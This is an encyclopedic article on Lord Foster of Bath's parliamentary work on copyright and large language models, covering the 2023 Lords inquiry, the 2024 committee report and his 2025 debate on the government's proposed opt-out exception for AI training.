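# Lord Foster of Bath on large language models and AI transparency

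## Don Foster's career and the copyright law behind his argument

Don Foster, Lord Foster of Bath, is a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the British Parliament. Born in 1947, he represented Bath in the House of Commons from 1992 to 2015, and he has worked on media and the creative industries for much of his time in both chambers. That work has drawn him into a dispute about large language models (LLMs), AI systems that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict and so produce language. Many of the works in this training data are in copyright, and developers have often used them without asking or paying the owners.

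Foster's record on AI consists mostly of questions and speeches, which span three successive stages of the British argument. In 2023 he questioned witnesses for the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee ("the committee") in its inquiry into LLMs. In January 2025 he called a debate on a government plan to let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners objected. Later that year he backed amendments from Baroness Kidron, a peer who belongs to no party, that would have made developers disclose which works they had used and how they had obtained them. In this dispute, "transparency" means that disclosure, not an explanation of how a model reaches its answers.

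### Career

Foster took a degree in physics and psychology at Keele University, taught science at a school in Kent and later lectured in education at Bristol. He also wrote and edited school science books, well before he argued in Parliament about what textbook authors should earn.

According to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career*, Foster was the Liberal Democrats' culture spokesman from July 2003 to May 2010, when record companies were fighting illegal file sharing. In the coalition government that followed, he became a junior minister for communities and local government in September 2012. He was then deputy chief whip, helping to get the government's MPs to vote with it, from October 2013 until May 2015. He entered the Lords later in 2015. UK Parliament's *Lord Foster of Bath* lists him as a member of the committee from 13 October 2021 to 31 January 2024, so he sat through the inquiry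 into LLMs but left days before the committee published its report in February.

On the day he left, he became chair of the Justice and Home Affairs Committee, which has pressed for legislation on facial recognition under him. Computer Weekly's *Lords shoplifting inquiry calls for facial recognition laws* reported on a November 2024 letter about shoplifting, in which the committee's members objected that a security guard could put someone on a private watchlist without telling them or the police, and asked for legislation setting minimum standards. Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* reported that Foster, speaking for himself, asked the Home Secretary in July 2026 to explain "why it's all taking so long". In *Government Response to the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's Letter*, the policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026), told him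 in August that the government had still not decided its approach to private use.

### His views on copyright before AI

Foster was arguing about unlicensed copying more than a decade before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he did not always side with copyright owners.

Under the Labour government's Digital Economy Bill of 2010, a copyright owner who spotted an illegal download would report the internet address to the service provider, which would write to the customer. If the letters did not reduce illegal downloading, ministers could order "technical measures", which meant slowing or cutting off customers' connections. In an early 2010 interview, Lib Dem Voice's *Don Foster on the Digital Economy Bill*, Foster said that the industry should first try cheap legal services such as Spotify, that the results should then be reviewed, and that he would support such sanctions only if the services had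 not worked. He partly blamed the music business for its own troubles, speaking of the "failure of the copyright owners" to keep up.

He took the same position when the Commons examined the Bill in detail on 7 April. He said the creative industries were losing hundreds of millions of pounds and action was necessary (Hansard, 2010). But he wanted technical measures used only as a last resort and on clear evidence, with extra time for Parliament to examine any order imposing them. He also wanted protection for universities, libraries and cafés, where many users share one connection. He criticised a new power for courts to block websites, which covered sites merely "likely to be" used for infringement and which he thought was broad enough to put Google at risk.

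That last objection was awkward for him, since Liberal Democrat peers had helped to write the earlier version of the blocking clause. ITPro's *Live blog* of the previous day's debate reports that he tried to blame Labour for it. When challenged again in committee, he admitted the change of position and said it would be foolish to ignore serious problems once people had pointed them out. Another MP called this "the most elegant of U-turns". The *Digital Economy Bill* list compiled by Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, includes Foster among the MPs who voted against the Bill that night.

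His fullest statement of principle came a year later, in a debate on the Hargreaves report. Ian Hargreaves, a professor at Cardiff, had reviewed intellectual property law for the government after the Prime Minister publicly asked whether British copyright was holding back the next Google. Some in the creative industries feared Hargreaves would recommend American "fair use", a defence under which courts decide case by case whether unlicensed copying was fair. He did not recommend it, and in a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Intellectual Property (Hargreaves Report)* (2011), Foster said he was very pleased.

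The part of that speech closest to the later AI dispute concerns a "digital copyright exchange", an online marketplace where owners would list their works for licensing. The report hinted that owners who stayed out might lose some legal protection. Foster thought this totally wrong. He said creators should be free to ignore the exchange, and the full force of the law should still apply if somebody "nicks my work". On this view, making a work is enough to protect it, and the owner cannot lose that protection by failing to fill in a form. That position leads easily to opposing a scheme in which owners who say nothing lose the right to refuse.

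He was wary of new exceptions to copyright too, though he did not reject them all. If a parody made a great deal of money, for example, he wanted the original creator to receive a share and have some say over the use. He also worried that a nominal licence fee for "orphan works", whose owners nobody can identify, would give users no reason to search hard for the author.

In February 2012 he returned to the theme after officials suggested a broad exception for copying in schools. Under one option, he told MPs, a publisher could print a single copy of a textbook, schools across the country could reproduce it, and the author would get nothing. He said there would then be "not a cat in hell's chance" of that author writing again (Parallel Parliament, *Intellectual Property Debate*, 2012). This argument about incentives assumes that free copies displace sales. That is plausible for a textbook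 sold only to schools, but harder to show for one web page among the billions in an LLM's training data, where the loss to any single author may be small or hard to trace.

Foster's belief that copying needs permission, and usually payment, is older than the AI dispute. There is less evidence from these years that he wanted copiers to disclose what they had copied. In the 2011 speech he wanted film, music and publishing to label their works in compatible ways, "so that we know where they all come from", but this was to help honest users find the owner and buy a licence. He came closer to the idea of disclosure in a remark about privacy. When BT tested Phorm, a system that tracked customers' browsing to target advertisements, Foster said it was almost impossible for the individual to take action, according to Parallel Parliament's *The Internet and Privacy Debate* (2010). An author who suspects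 that a company has trained a model on her books is in a similar position.

### Why training involves copying

A songwriter who writes a lyric and owns its copyright is the rights holder, and she might allow a website to display the words. A developer's crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and copies their content, saves the page to the developer's storage. The developer strips out the menus and advertisements, removes duplicates and adds the remaining text to a dataset with millions of other pages. During training, computers load the lyric into memory in pieces, the model predicts each next fragment of text, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the prediction a little better.

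By the end, the developer has copied the lyric several times. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the main British statute, gives the owner the exclusive right to copy a work and counts electronic storage as copying. It is harder to say whether the finished model also contains a copy, because it holds a very large set of numbers from which it can sometimes, but usually cannot, reproduce a well-known text. The songwriter can complain without settling that question. If the copying took place in Britain, she can point to the saved page and the dataset, and the developer then needs a licence or a copyright exception.

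### The exceptions

One copyright exception covers text and data mining (TDM), the copying of works for computer analysis. It began with the same Hargreaves report that Foster debated in 2011. He did not mention mining in his speech, although the next speaker in Hansard's *Westminster Hall* (2011) approved of an exception for it. That August the government promised a wide exception for non-commercial research. The National Centre for Text Mining was delighted, and its notice, NaCTeM (2011), quotes the plan. Times Higher Education's *MPs warn against copyright exception for data mining* (2012) reported that a Commons committee had urged ministers to resist free mining of scientific papers and to look at shared licensing first. The coalition brought the exception into law in 2014, while Foster was its deputy chief whip, a post that obliged him to support government business regardless of his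 own view.

The 2014 exception lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis, provided that the sole purpose is non-commercial research and the researcher acknowledges the source where practical. A contract cannot remove this right. For example, neither the songwriters nor a website's terms of use can stop a university linguist from copying ten thousand lyrics to study rhyme. But she may not pass her copies to a company without the copyright owner's permission, and a company cannot use the exception to copy lyrics for a product it will sell.

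A commercial developer might turn instead to the exception for temporary copies. It came into British law in 2003 from a European Union directive, whose drafters had ordinary internet use in mind. When a fan reads the lyric online, her browser makes one copy on her screen and another in its cache, and the exception means she doesn't need a licence for either. It applies only if the copy is transient or incidental and is an essential part of a technological process. The copy's only purpose must be to transmit the work across a network or to enable a lawful use, and it must have no economic value of its own. A developer can argue that the fragments passing through a computer's memory during training are transient. The argument looks much weaker for a dataset that engineers keep for months and reuse. Even the transient copies must serve an otherwise lawful use, and whether training is lawful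 is the point in dispute. No British court had settled how the exception applies to training when Foster took up the subject in 2025.

Another gap remains however the exceptions are read, because British copyright law governs only copying done in Britain. A developer that gathers and stores the lyric in the United States is subject to American law for those acts and can plead fair use, the defence Foster had been glad to keep out of Britain.

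### Opting out, and the plan of 2022

Ordinarily, a developer that wants to use a lyric has to find the songwriter or her publisher and get permission first, and if she never replies it cannot use the lyric. Under a rights reservation, or opt-out, scheme, the developer may train on the lyric unless she has expressly objected. She therefore has to learn that crawlers exist, discover where her words appear and attach a machine-readable objection, perhaps on a website that somebody else runs. This may be a nuisance for a large publisher with a legal department, but a songwriter working alone could have a right she mostly cannot use in practice.

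The government's proposal of June 2022 went further. It would have created a TDM exception for any purpose, including commercial use, with no opt-out for rights holders. Developers would still have needed lawful access, so publishers could have kept charging for database access, but this requirement would not have protected songwriters whose lyrics were freely available online. Musicians, publishers and news organisations protested. In January 2023 the committee, with Foster as a member, called on the government to pause the plan, and in February the minister George Freeman told MPs that it would not go ahead. In December 2024 a new government consulted on another broad exception, this time with an opt-out, and Foster raised this plan in the Lords the following month.

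### What a peer can do about it

A Lords select committee is a small group of peers from several parties that takes written evidence, questions witnesses in public and publishes recommendations. The government is expected to reply, usually within two months, but it can reject all of them. Peers have more influence over a bill, because an amendment that wins a vote in the Lords goes into the text, and the Commons must then accept it, reject it or propose an alternative. The bill goes back and forth until both chambers agree on the wording, a stage known as ping-pong. By convention, the Lords usually gives way eventually to the elected Commons.

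## The 2023 to 2024 inquiry into large language models

The committee opened its inquiry in July 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to UK Parliament's *Large language models*, it wanted to establish how Britain should respond to the opportunities and risks of LLMs over the next one to three years. The government had published a white paper in March that left AI mostly to existing regulators. SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee launches inquiry into large language models* (2023) reported growing calls for better safeguards.

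Baroness Stowell, a Conservative peer, chaired the committee, which held thirteen evidence sessions between 12 September and 28 November. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 12 September does not list Foster as present, and neither does the transcript of the first panel on 19 September. He attended both sessions on 17 October, when the witnesses discussed the government's AI strategy and white paper. When Stowell asked him that afternoon whether he had a question, he replied, according to the committee's transcript, "I am pondering, but no." In November he questioned witnesses about training data on three days.

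### What the companies had promised

Foster had raised the subject before the inquiry began. On 20 June 2023 the committee took evidence from Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta on a competition bill. Apple had complained in writing that the bill did not protect its intellectual property, and Foster invited its representative, Kyle Andeer, to say more. Andeer said that forcing Apple to open up its technology would infringe its rights. Foster then asked whether Apple should have to get licences for the data it collected to develop AI.

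Andeer, who had just defended Apple's own property, said Apple always made sure that it compensated rights holders. Foster asked the other companies for a quick yes or no, but the hearing transcript shows that none gave one. Microsoft's witness said the company trained its models in accordance with the law and paid rights holders. Google's said it always sought to comply with intellectual property laws. Amazon's agreed with Google's statement but was not sure she had understood the broader question, and Meta's said it complied with all applicable laws. Amazon and Meta offered to write with more detail.

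Google, Amazon and Meta had therefore promised to obey the law without saying whether they thought the law required them to pay.

### The copyright hearing of 7 November

Foster returned to those assurances at a committee session on copyright. Stowell gave him the first question. He quoted Google's statement, said that Amazon and Meta had agreed, and asked what the companies had meant by compliance. He did not mention that Amazon had been uncertain about the question.

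Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, replied that the companies were not complying at all. He pointed to Books3, a database of 120,000 pirated books which, he said, developers had fed into their models. He added that publishers could also tell from the models' output that developers had trained them on published books. In the committee's transcript for 7 November, he argued that developers infringed copyright when they collected the works, when they stored them and when they handled them.

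Hayleigh Bosher, who taught intellectual property law at Brunel University, said she represented neither side. She thought a developer needed a licence because it reproduced works when it took them in, when it ran the program and possibly when the model produced its output. When Foster asked, she confirmed that she agreed with Conway but accepted that other people read the law differently. She later declined to say that every AI system infringed copyright, because some developers had licences and others had disclosed too little for anyone to know.

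Richard Mollet spoke for RELX, which publishes scientific and legal research and also builds AI tools. He too thought developers had not always respected copyright. Foster pressed him on how Google could have made its claim. Mollet suggested that the companies might have had American law in mind, since some people maintained that fair use allowed training on copyrighted works. He added that he was no expert on American law and did not know what the companies had meant. He said it was "pretty clear" that in Britain a commercial company needed the rights holder's permission to copy works for text and data mining.

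The three agreed, but no major LLM developer was on the panel, and Conway and Mollet both spoke for publishers. Foster had been present three weeks earlier, at the first session of 17 October, when Jeremy Silver took a different view of the law. Silver ran Digital Catapult, a publicly funded body that helps companies adopt new technology. He said that training, at least technically, did not make a copy. He thought the spirit of copyright law favoured rights holders but that Parliament would have to change the law's wording to protect them. Ministers needed only to confirm the existing law if Bosher was right, but on Silver's view that would achieve nothing. Silver's account fits the finished model better than the copying done beforehand.

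The witnesses also explained why transparency mattered. Lord Hall of Birkenhead, a former director-general of the BBC, asked whether a copyright owner could cope with information on such a scale. Conway said an author should at least be able to ask a developer whether it had used her book, and get an answer. Since few authors would want to write to every company, he preferred a searchable central database. Bosher pointed out that copyright is a private right, so owners mostly have to enforce it themselves, and they cannot do that without knowing who has used their work. Mollet mentioned a proposal in the European Parliament to make developers publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the protected works they had used.

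Stowell asked about opting out, which rights holders already had to do under European law if they did not want commercial companies to mine their works. Mollet said this worked "tolerably well", although it was harder to attach a machine-readable refusal to individual works scattered around the internet than to a whole platform.

Foster also asked the last question, which was about which country's law applied at each stage if a developer built a model in the United States and someone adapted it for use in Britain. Bosher said that in general an owner could sue where the harm occurred. Foster then imagined that the developer had used one of Lord Hall's books, which sold around the world, and asked whether Hall would have to sue in every country. Stowell suggested that this had no simple answer. "Yes, but we need to know," Foster said, and Bosher agreed to write to the committee.

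Mollet's rule for Britain would not help Hall if the developer had done all its copying in America.

### Meta, Microsoft and Google

A week later Foster asked Rob Sherman of Meta and Owen Larter of Microsoft about payment. He told them that, as he read the law, it was "pretty clear" that a company needed a licence if it took in text to train an LLM for a commercial product, and asked what they were doing to comply.

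Sherman said he was no expert in copyright, and Foster replied, "Neither am I." Sherman explained that Meta used publicly available data and was discussing ways for website owners to signal whether they wanted crawlers to copy their pages. But publicly available works can still be in copyright, and Foster asked whether Meta was confident that it had used no copyrightable data. Sherman said he was not the right person to answer. Meta's paper introducing its LLaMA model that February had listed Books3 among the training data, but neither man mentioned this.

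Foster next asked whether Meta accepted in principle that it should pay to train on copyrighted material for commercial purposes. According to the transcript for 14 November, Sherman supported giving rights holders some control over their works, but he did not want the law to force developers to make a separate agreement with every owner or to pay for content that had no economic value to them.

Larter said that an LLM learned associations between ideas and did not necessarily take the underlying works. He noted that the European Union and Japan had exceptions for text and data mining, and said that Microsoft would take on the legal risk if customers faced copyright claims over output from its Copilot assistants. Foster welcomed that commitment but said he was asking about the creation of the model, and whether an owner whose work had gone into it for profit should be "reimbursed". When Larter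 answered that models needed large datasets, Foster said that nobody disputed the complexity, and that payment might come through some universal agreement. He was "merely asking" whether Microsoft shared his view.

Larter never said yes or no. His best argument was that if training data became too hard to obtain, only very large companies would be able to build models. This is a reasonable worry, since a company like Microsoft can afford licensing deals that a start-up cannot. But it matters as much for how to arrange licensing as for whether to require it. Conway had suggested collective licences a week earlier, partly to help smaller developers that could not negotiate with each publisher.

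The exchange is the clearest evidence from the inquiry of Foster's own view. He told the witnesses that he believed creators should be paid and invited them to agree, whereas before he had only asked witnesses to explain the law.

Foster attended Google DeepMind's evidence session on 21 November but left the copyright questions to Baroness Featherstone, a fellow Liberal Democrat. Zoubin Ghahramani, the company's vice-president of research, said that nobody kept a register of the copyright status of everything on the web, so the company's tools could not check each page. Google let website owners opt out instead. He also said that developers could not yet completely remove a work's effect from a model they had already trained. An owner who opted out after a model was trained would therefore have to wait for the next model for the opt-out to take full effect.

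Lord Kamall asked both witnesses that day about a proposal for developers to keep records that rights holders could inspect. Ghahramani thought it technically challenging. Jonas Andrulis, who ran the German developer Aleph Alpha, gave the example of someone sending a friend a passage from Harry Potter in an online chat. A company could obtain the chat legitimately and still end up with J. K. Rowling's words in its dataset. He feared that a duty to search for and remove such fragments would be a massive burden on smaller companies. The example is a good argument against expecting a perfect list of works, but it gives a developer little reason not to name a collection it has deliberately downloaded, such as Books3.

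### The minister's answers

Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI and intellectual property, gave evidence at the final hearing, on 28 November. The Intellectual Property Office, the government agency responsible for copyright, had brought developers and rights holders together to write a voluntary code. Camrose had hoped to have it by the end of the year, but both sides had asked for more time. He preferred agreement to legislation, partly because strict British rules might lead developers to train their models abroad.

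Foster asked the minister, Camrose, how he understood the current law and whether LLM developers should pay for the data. Camrose gave the usual rule about permission and exceptions, but said the answer could vary with the model, because copyright protects creative content and not the information within it. A developer may want only the information in a newspaper article, but it usually copies the article to get it. When Stowell asked for a formal statement of the government's legal position, Camrose worried that no single statement would suit every case.

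Foster then argued that the safety and usefulness of an LLM depended on the quality of its training data. He asked whether the minister would accept that there was a significant benefit in insisting on transparency about that data, "whether or not you have to pay for it". Mollet had made much the same argument on 7 November, and both used the phrase "garbage in, garbage out". Foster's version separated disclosure from payment, so a minister could accept it without first settling the copyright dispute.

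According to the transcript, Camrose called the premise "well made" and referred to a recently published standard for recording algorithmic transparency. That standard was for public bodies describing the tools they used, so an author could not have used it to find out what a private developer had copied. Camrose wanted to test the existing approach and gather evidence before deciding whether to impose a legal duty.

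### The report of February 2024

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* (HL Paper 54) on 2 February 2024. Conventus Law (2024) reported that the committee expected LLMs to bring changes comparable with the invention of the internet. The committee also wanted more computing power, better skills and more support for British start-ups.

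The committee's main complaint was that government policy had focused too much on a narrow idea of AI safety. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had served on the government's disbanded AI Council, had told members on 17 October that ministers were looking down a "tunnel" of safety and security risks while work on skills and adoption slipped. Camrose acknowledged that the emphasis had shifted after the March white paper. The committee asked ministers to give more weight to the technology's opportunities and its more immediate risks, such as fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation.

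It also recommended making fair competition an explicit aim of AI policy, and warned against letting the largest developers shape regulation in their own interests. It called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. Camrose had defended the voluntary commitments under which leading companies agreed to hand over models for evaluation, but had confirmed that no Chinese company had signed up.

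The committee gave less space to the most extreme dangers. It defined a catastrophe as an event on the scale of thousands of deaths in Britain and tens of billions in damage. It thought one was unlikely within three years but could not rule it out. It was almost certain that no existential threat would appear in those three years, and thought one highly unlikely within a decade. It wanted the government to keep watching for such risks without being distracted from more immediate ones.

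Lord Lipsey, a Labour peer, argued that even a small chance of AI killing everyone deserved attention, just as a small chance of a giant meteor would. Hall replied that AI would not do that in our lifetimes, and that regulating facial recognition mattered more to her. Andrulis was less sure about the next generation of models, saying that earlier ones had surprised some of the best researchers and that nobody was completely certain of having everything under control. The committee admitted that it lacked warning signs for a sudden and uncontrollable rise in capabilities, which makes its confidence about the next ten years harder to justify.

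The committee was much less patient with the government in Chapter 8, which dealt with copyright. In a summary quoted in Copyright Agency's *UK Parliamentary report on Gen AI urges copyright compliance and licensing* (2024), it accused some technology companies of using copyrighted material without permission and "reaping vast financial rewards". It accepted that the law was complicated but thought the principles were clear. Tobitt's *Copyright, news and gen AI* (2024) reports that the committee said the government could not "sit on its hands" for a decade waiting for the courts.

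The committee asked ministers to publish their view on whether copyright law gave rights holders enough protection and, if there was major uncertainty, to set out options for changing it. Foster and Stowell had failed to get this statement from Camrose. The committee also set a deadline of spring 2024 for the talks on a voluntary code, after which it said the government should prepare to settle the dispute itself, with legislation if necessary.

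Under the code, developers would say whether their crawlers were collecting pages to train generative AI or for some other purpose. If one crawler served both training and search, a newspaper that blocked it to avoid training might also disappear from search results. The code would also give rights holders a way to check whether their works were in the training data. Separately, the committee wanted the government to work with licensing agencies on large, high-quality datasets that developers could use lawfully, and to encourage good practice through its own purchasing.

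A developer could have avoided both kinds of disclosure by refusing to sign the code. Two years later, long after Foster had left, the same committee asked for transparency obligations in law, as PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* (2026) reported.

The 2024 report is a collective text, so it does not show Foster's own view on each point. Its positions on payment and transparency were in line with his questions. But it said that the code should let creators exercise their rights "whether on an opt-in or opt-out basis", which is hard to reconcile with his 2011 argument that owners should keep full protection without having to do anything. His questions about training data do not indicate whether he agreed with the report's forecasts of catastrophe.

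### The government's response and the Lords debate

The talks on a voluntary code collapsed within days. On 6 February the government said that the working group would not be able to agree one, so there was no code to include the committee's proposals for crawlers and for checking training data.

In its formal response on 2 May, the government declined to give a view on the copyright disputes, which it said were for the courts to decide, according to Computer Weekly. The committee had asked for the government's opinion because court cases could take years and might settle only the facts of one dispute. The government also repeated that it would not legislate on AI until it fully understood the risks and how to reduce them.

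Stowell replied the same day in a letter to Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary. She called the government's record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating" and said ministers avoided taking sides on a contentious subject. UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report* also quotes her argument that ministers' reluctance to act amounted to endorsing what technology companies were doing. She contrasted the effort ministers had put into copyright with their work on AI safety.

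The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, after Labour had won a general election, so ministers from the new government had to answer it. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records that Stowell opened the debate. Foster does not appear to have spoken. Featherstone argued on behalf of creators, telling the House that much of the data mining had been done without permission or compensation and that copyright law was "absolutely clear".

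Lord Strasburger objected instead that only seven of the report's 259 paragraphs dealt with the danger of losing control of AI. Seven paragraphs gave the committee little room to defend the prediction it chose to make about the next decade, though counting paragraphs is a crude test and the committee had set out to look only three years ahead.

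## Foster's January 2025 debate on the opt-out plan

Foster gave his fullest speech on AI on 30 January 2025, in a debate held in a side room that lasted less than an hour and could not end in a vote. He spoke about the consultation paper on copyright that the new Labour government had published six weeks earlier.

### The consultation

The UK government published *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 17 December and asked for replies by 25 February. Ministers wanted rights holders to control the use of their works and have a chance of payment. They also wanted developers to have easy, lawful access to large amounts of online material and to be more open about what they used.

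Ministers set out four options. Option 0 was to leave the law alone, which they thought would keep copyright owners struggling to enforce their rights and expose developers, especially small ones, to legal risk. Option 1 would have required a licence for all training, even for models trained abroad and then offered in Britain. Ministers feared that developers would invest elsewhere or keep their best models out of the country, and that owners might earn no more from licences than before. Option 2 was a text and data mining exception for any purpose with few or no restrictions, much like the plan the previous government dropped in 2023. Ministers said this would leave owners unable to control the use of their works or seek payment for it.

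The government preferred Option 3, a text and data mining (TDM) exception with an opt-out. It would cover commercial use of any work to which a company had lawful access, including anything freely available online, unless the owner had objected in a machine-readable form. A newspaper could reserve its whole archive and charge developers to use it, but developers could use a blogger's work for free if she had never heard of the scheme. The government later moved away from this preference and reviewed all four options again in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

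The European Union already had a similar exception, but the UK government admitted that it was not always clear what counted as a valid reservation there, or whether the rule had led to more licensing.

Ministers promised not to introduce the exception without measures on transparency and an effective way to opt out. They did not think the existing tools were good enough. The most common is robots.txt, a file listing the crawlers that a website's owner wants to keep out. More than half of news publishers used it against the main AI crawlers, but a copyright owner could not use it to protect one photograph on somebody else's site. Copyright owners could also attach a notice to a file or add a work to a "do not train" register. Developers did not have to offer such systems and did not consistently adopt the standards for notices.

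### Foster's argument

Foster entered the ballot for a debate before anyone knew when the Lords would reach the Kidron amendments. His debate took place two days after peers passed the amendments by 145 votes to 126, as Alliance News reported in *UK government defeat in Lords over protecting copyright from AI* (2025). He told the House that he had supported them and that the "theft" of British creators' work had to stop.

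That week American AI companies had accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using their models to train its own. Foster wondered how they had "the gall" to complain, according to the debate text in Parallel Parliament's *Creative Industries* (2025). "Theft" was a campaigner's word for what would legally be copyright infringement, which an owner has to prove in court.

Foster began by saying that creators were not against AI, and that they had adopted it early and worked alongside developers. The minister later said that more than 38% of creative businesses had used AI by September 2024, which supports this. Foster objected that many creators already earned little and would stop creating if developers used their work without paying, which would cut off the good new material that AI companies needed.

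Lord Freyberg, a crossbench peer and artist, said visual artists had a median income of £12,500, 47% lower than in 2010. The figures support Foster's point about poverty but fit less well with his prediction that creators will give up. Much of the fall came before generative AI, and the creators Freyberg described were still going, juggling several jobs to survive. A developer also loses almost nothing if one novelist stops writing, so it has little self-interested reason to pay her.

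The argument is stronger for news because, as Lord Black of Brentwood, deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group, pointed out, AI search tools depend on up-to-date reporting. A company cannot get coverage of recent events, such as yesterday's council meeting, from a larger archive of old articles.

Foster then said he was "unconvinced by arguments of legal uncertainty" and wanted ministers to help creators enforce their rights instead of "sowing seeds of doubt". The consultation partly supported his view. Ministers called the application of copyright to training "disputed" in their foreword, but a few paragraphs later accepted that copying works to train a model required a licence unless an exception applied. The dispute was therefore mainly about the exceptions and copying done abroad.

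Lord Clement-Jones, a fellow Liberal Democrat, also thought the law was clear. He noted that OpenAI had signed agreements with publishers such as News Corp and Axel Springer. Those deals are good evidence that licensing is practical, but a company may buy a licence for convenience, better access or protection from a lawsuit without believing that the law requires one.

Foster did not think the law was perfect. Some developers had said they could rely on the exception for temporary copies, and he asked the minister to confirm that nobody had intended this and to clarify the point in law. The request was sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that there was no real uncertainty.

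Finally, Foster argued that ministers should assess the effects in detail before changing the law. He said they had done "little or none" of this work, and warned them not to risk creative industries worth £124 billion on "a leap in the dark". That figure covers the whole sector, including advertising and video games, and nobody had worked out how much of it the exception would put at risk.

### What he wanted developers to disclose

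Foster put his demands on transparency as questions to the minister. He said developers should give "a granular level of detail" about the works they had ingested. Saying that a model had learned from publicly available web pages would not be enough, because a photographer would need to find out whether a developer had used a particular picture.

He linked this to the opt-out because, without such detail, a developer could not prove that it had left out works whose owners had objected. His demand went further than the "sufficiently detailed summary" that Richard Mollet had described to the committee in 2023. He did not explain how a company should identify every work in billions of web pages, a difficulty witnesses had raised in the same inquiry.

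He also wanted developers to give details of the crawlers they had used and an assurance that they had designed them to read and respect machine-readable opt-outs. Website owners cannot easily block crawlers they cannot identify, and Clement-Jones explained that developers could copy a website without declaring who they were, or collect pages for one purpose and then use them for training.

Foster's third demand concerned the information attached to a file. A photographer might embed her name and a notice refusing AI training in a picture, but a website can remove both when it processes the file. Other people then share the picture without the notice. Foster called such material "floating content" and said there were strong arguments for a law against removing rights reservations.

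Foster said that disclosure would only provide evidence of whether a developer had obeyed the law. If the photographer still had to go to court for compensation, he asked, "how will that move us on from where we are today?" A minister in the Commons had said that justice should not be available only to rights holders with deep pockets. Foster agreed and asked what route the government had in mind. He did not suggest one himself, although in 2023 he had told Microsoft that payment might come through some universal agreement.

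### The minister's answers

Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister, replied for the government. He said the aim was "quite the opposite of theft", because creators often could not control or charge for the use of their work under existing arrangements. He would not commit to specific legislation while the consultation was open.

| Foster's question | Vallance's reply |
|---|---|
| What assessment had ministers made of the effect on creators? | A 22-page options assessment, without detailed economic data |
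| What examples were there of workable opt-outs? | Tools existed but were "not good enough yet"; he named no product |
| Had developers promised to take licences? | Unanswered |
| Would opt-outs arrive at different times for different kinds of work, leaving some with less protection? | Unanswered |
| Would rights holders have a formal role in approving a system as workable? | Unanswered; he said only that it had to work for creators as well as others |
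| Would the law make clear that the temporary copies exception did not cover training? | The consultation had asked about this; no commitment |
| Would ministers ban the stripping of rights reservations? | Unanswered; he said metadata could be useful |
| Should developers disclose individual works and their crawlers? | Transparency was "fundamental", but he did not say how much detail he wanted |
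| How could creators get justice outside the courts? | Through an easy reimbursement mechanism; no details |
| Would existing law still apply to past infringement? | Unanswered |

Vallance could reasonably decline to promise a ban on stripping metadata while the consultation was open. But the consultation was a poor reason for his silence about licences, since Foster had asked whether developers had already given an assurance. Vallance may have run out of time, as he had only about twelve minutes to answer Foster and several other peers.

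Vallance's best reply was about the impact assessment. He said it was "not correct" that no appraisal existed, because the government had published one alongside the consultation and the independent Regulatory Policy Committee had given it a green rating. This was a fair correction of Black, who had told the House that there was no impact assessment. Foster had been more careful, saying "little or none". Vallance conceded that the document contained no detailed economic data because little was publicly available, and said that collecting more was one of the main reasons for consulting.

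The government had compared its options but chose a preferred one before it could estimate what creators would lose. At the start of his speech, Foster accepted that Vallance wanted a genuine consultation but complained that ministers seemed to have decided some of the direction in advance.

Foster raised the opt-out plan again on 10 February, during questions on AI regulation. He said ministers should ideally drop it. If they continued, he asked, would Vallance rule out any mechanism without "the full support of rights holders, and if not, why not?" Vallance refused because rights holders did not all have the same views, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He promised only a solution that worked for both creators and access.

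Vallance was right about that question. Taken literally, full support would have given every owner a veto. An illustrator who feared the paperwork could have blocked a system that a large publisher might welcome because it helped to sell licences. But he did not address Foster's more modest request from January. Ministers could have given organisations representing authors, musicians and publishers a formal vote on whether a system worked, without requiring them to be unanimous.

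### The museum visitor's photograph

Freyberg gave an example of how an opt-out could fail. An artist reserves the rights in a painting, but a museum visitor photographs it and posts the picture on a social media platform whose terms allow AI training on users' uploads. A developer can then train on the painting without visiting the artist's website or seeing the reservation. The artist's only sure protection would be to ask museums to ban photography.

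The UK government had already noted that a reservation on one copy of a work would not protect other copies, and suggested that developers might have to try to avoid those too. It asked the public what developers should do, but did not propose a method. Software can match a photograph to a painting in a register, though it may struggle if the photograph was taken from an odd angle or shows only part of the canvas.

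Under existing law, the artist does not have to attach anything to the visitor's photograph. The visitor cannot license rights she does not own, and a developer copying the picture in Britain still needs permission or an exception. Under an opt-out, the developer could argue that the copy it found had no rights reservation attached. The example therefore supports Foster's view that the burden should not fall on the owner.

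The example also poses a problem for Foster's own proposals. The photograph never contained the artist's metadata, so a ban on stripping metadata would not help her. A developer's list might record the picture under the visitor's username, so she would not find it by searching for her own name.

Black said that more than 40% of the hundred leading English-language news websites did not block any AI crawlers, even though they had the knowledge and resources to do so. He took this as a sign of how heavy the burden would be for everyone else. Some of those publishers may have allowed crawlers deliberately, perhaps hoping to appear in AI search results.

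### Camrose on enforcement

Viscount Camrose, who had answered Foster's questions as a minister in 2023, now spoke for the Conservative opposition. He agreed that developers too often used copyrighted works without permission, but worried about "creating laws we cannot enforce". To enforce their rights, owners need to know whether a developer used their work and in which country. A company determined to train on copyrighted material could do so in any country, and Camrose doubted that it would be diligent about telling the owners. He argued that a law owners could not enforce might be worse than useless, because it would give people false confidence.

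Foster's disclosure demand deals with the first half of this objection, at least for companies that comply. An author could check a developer's list for her novel instead of guessing from a model's answers whether the developer had used it. A dishonest company could still leave the novel off its list. Foster did not say who would check the lists or what penalty a company would face for a false one.

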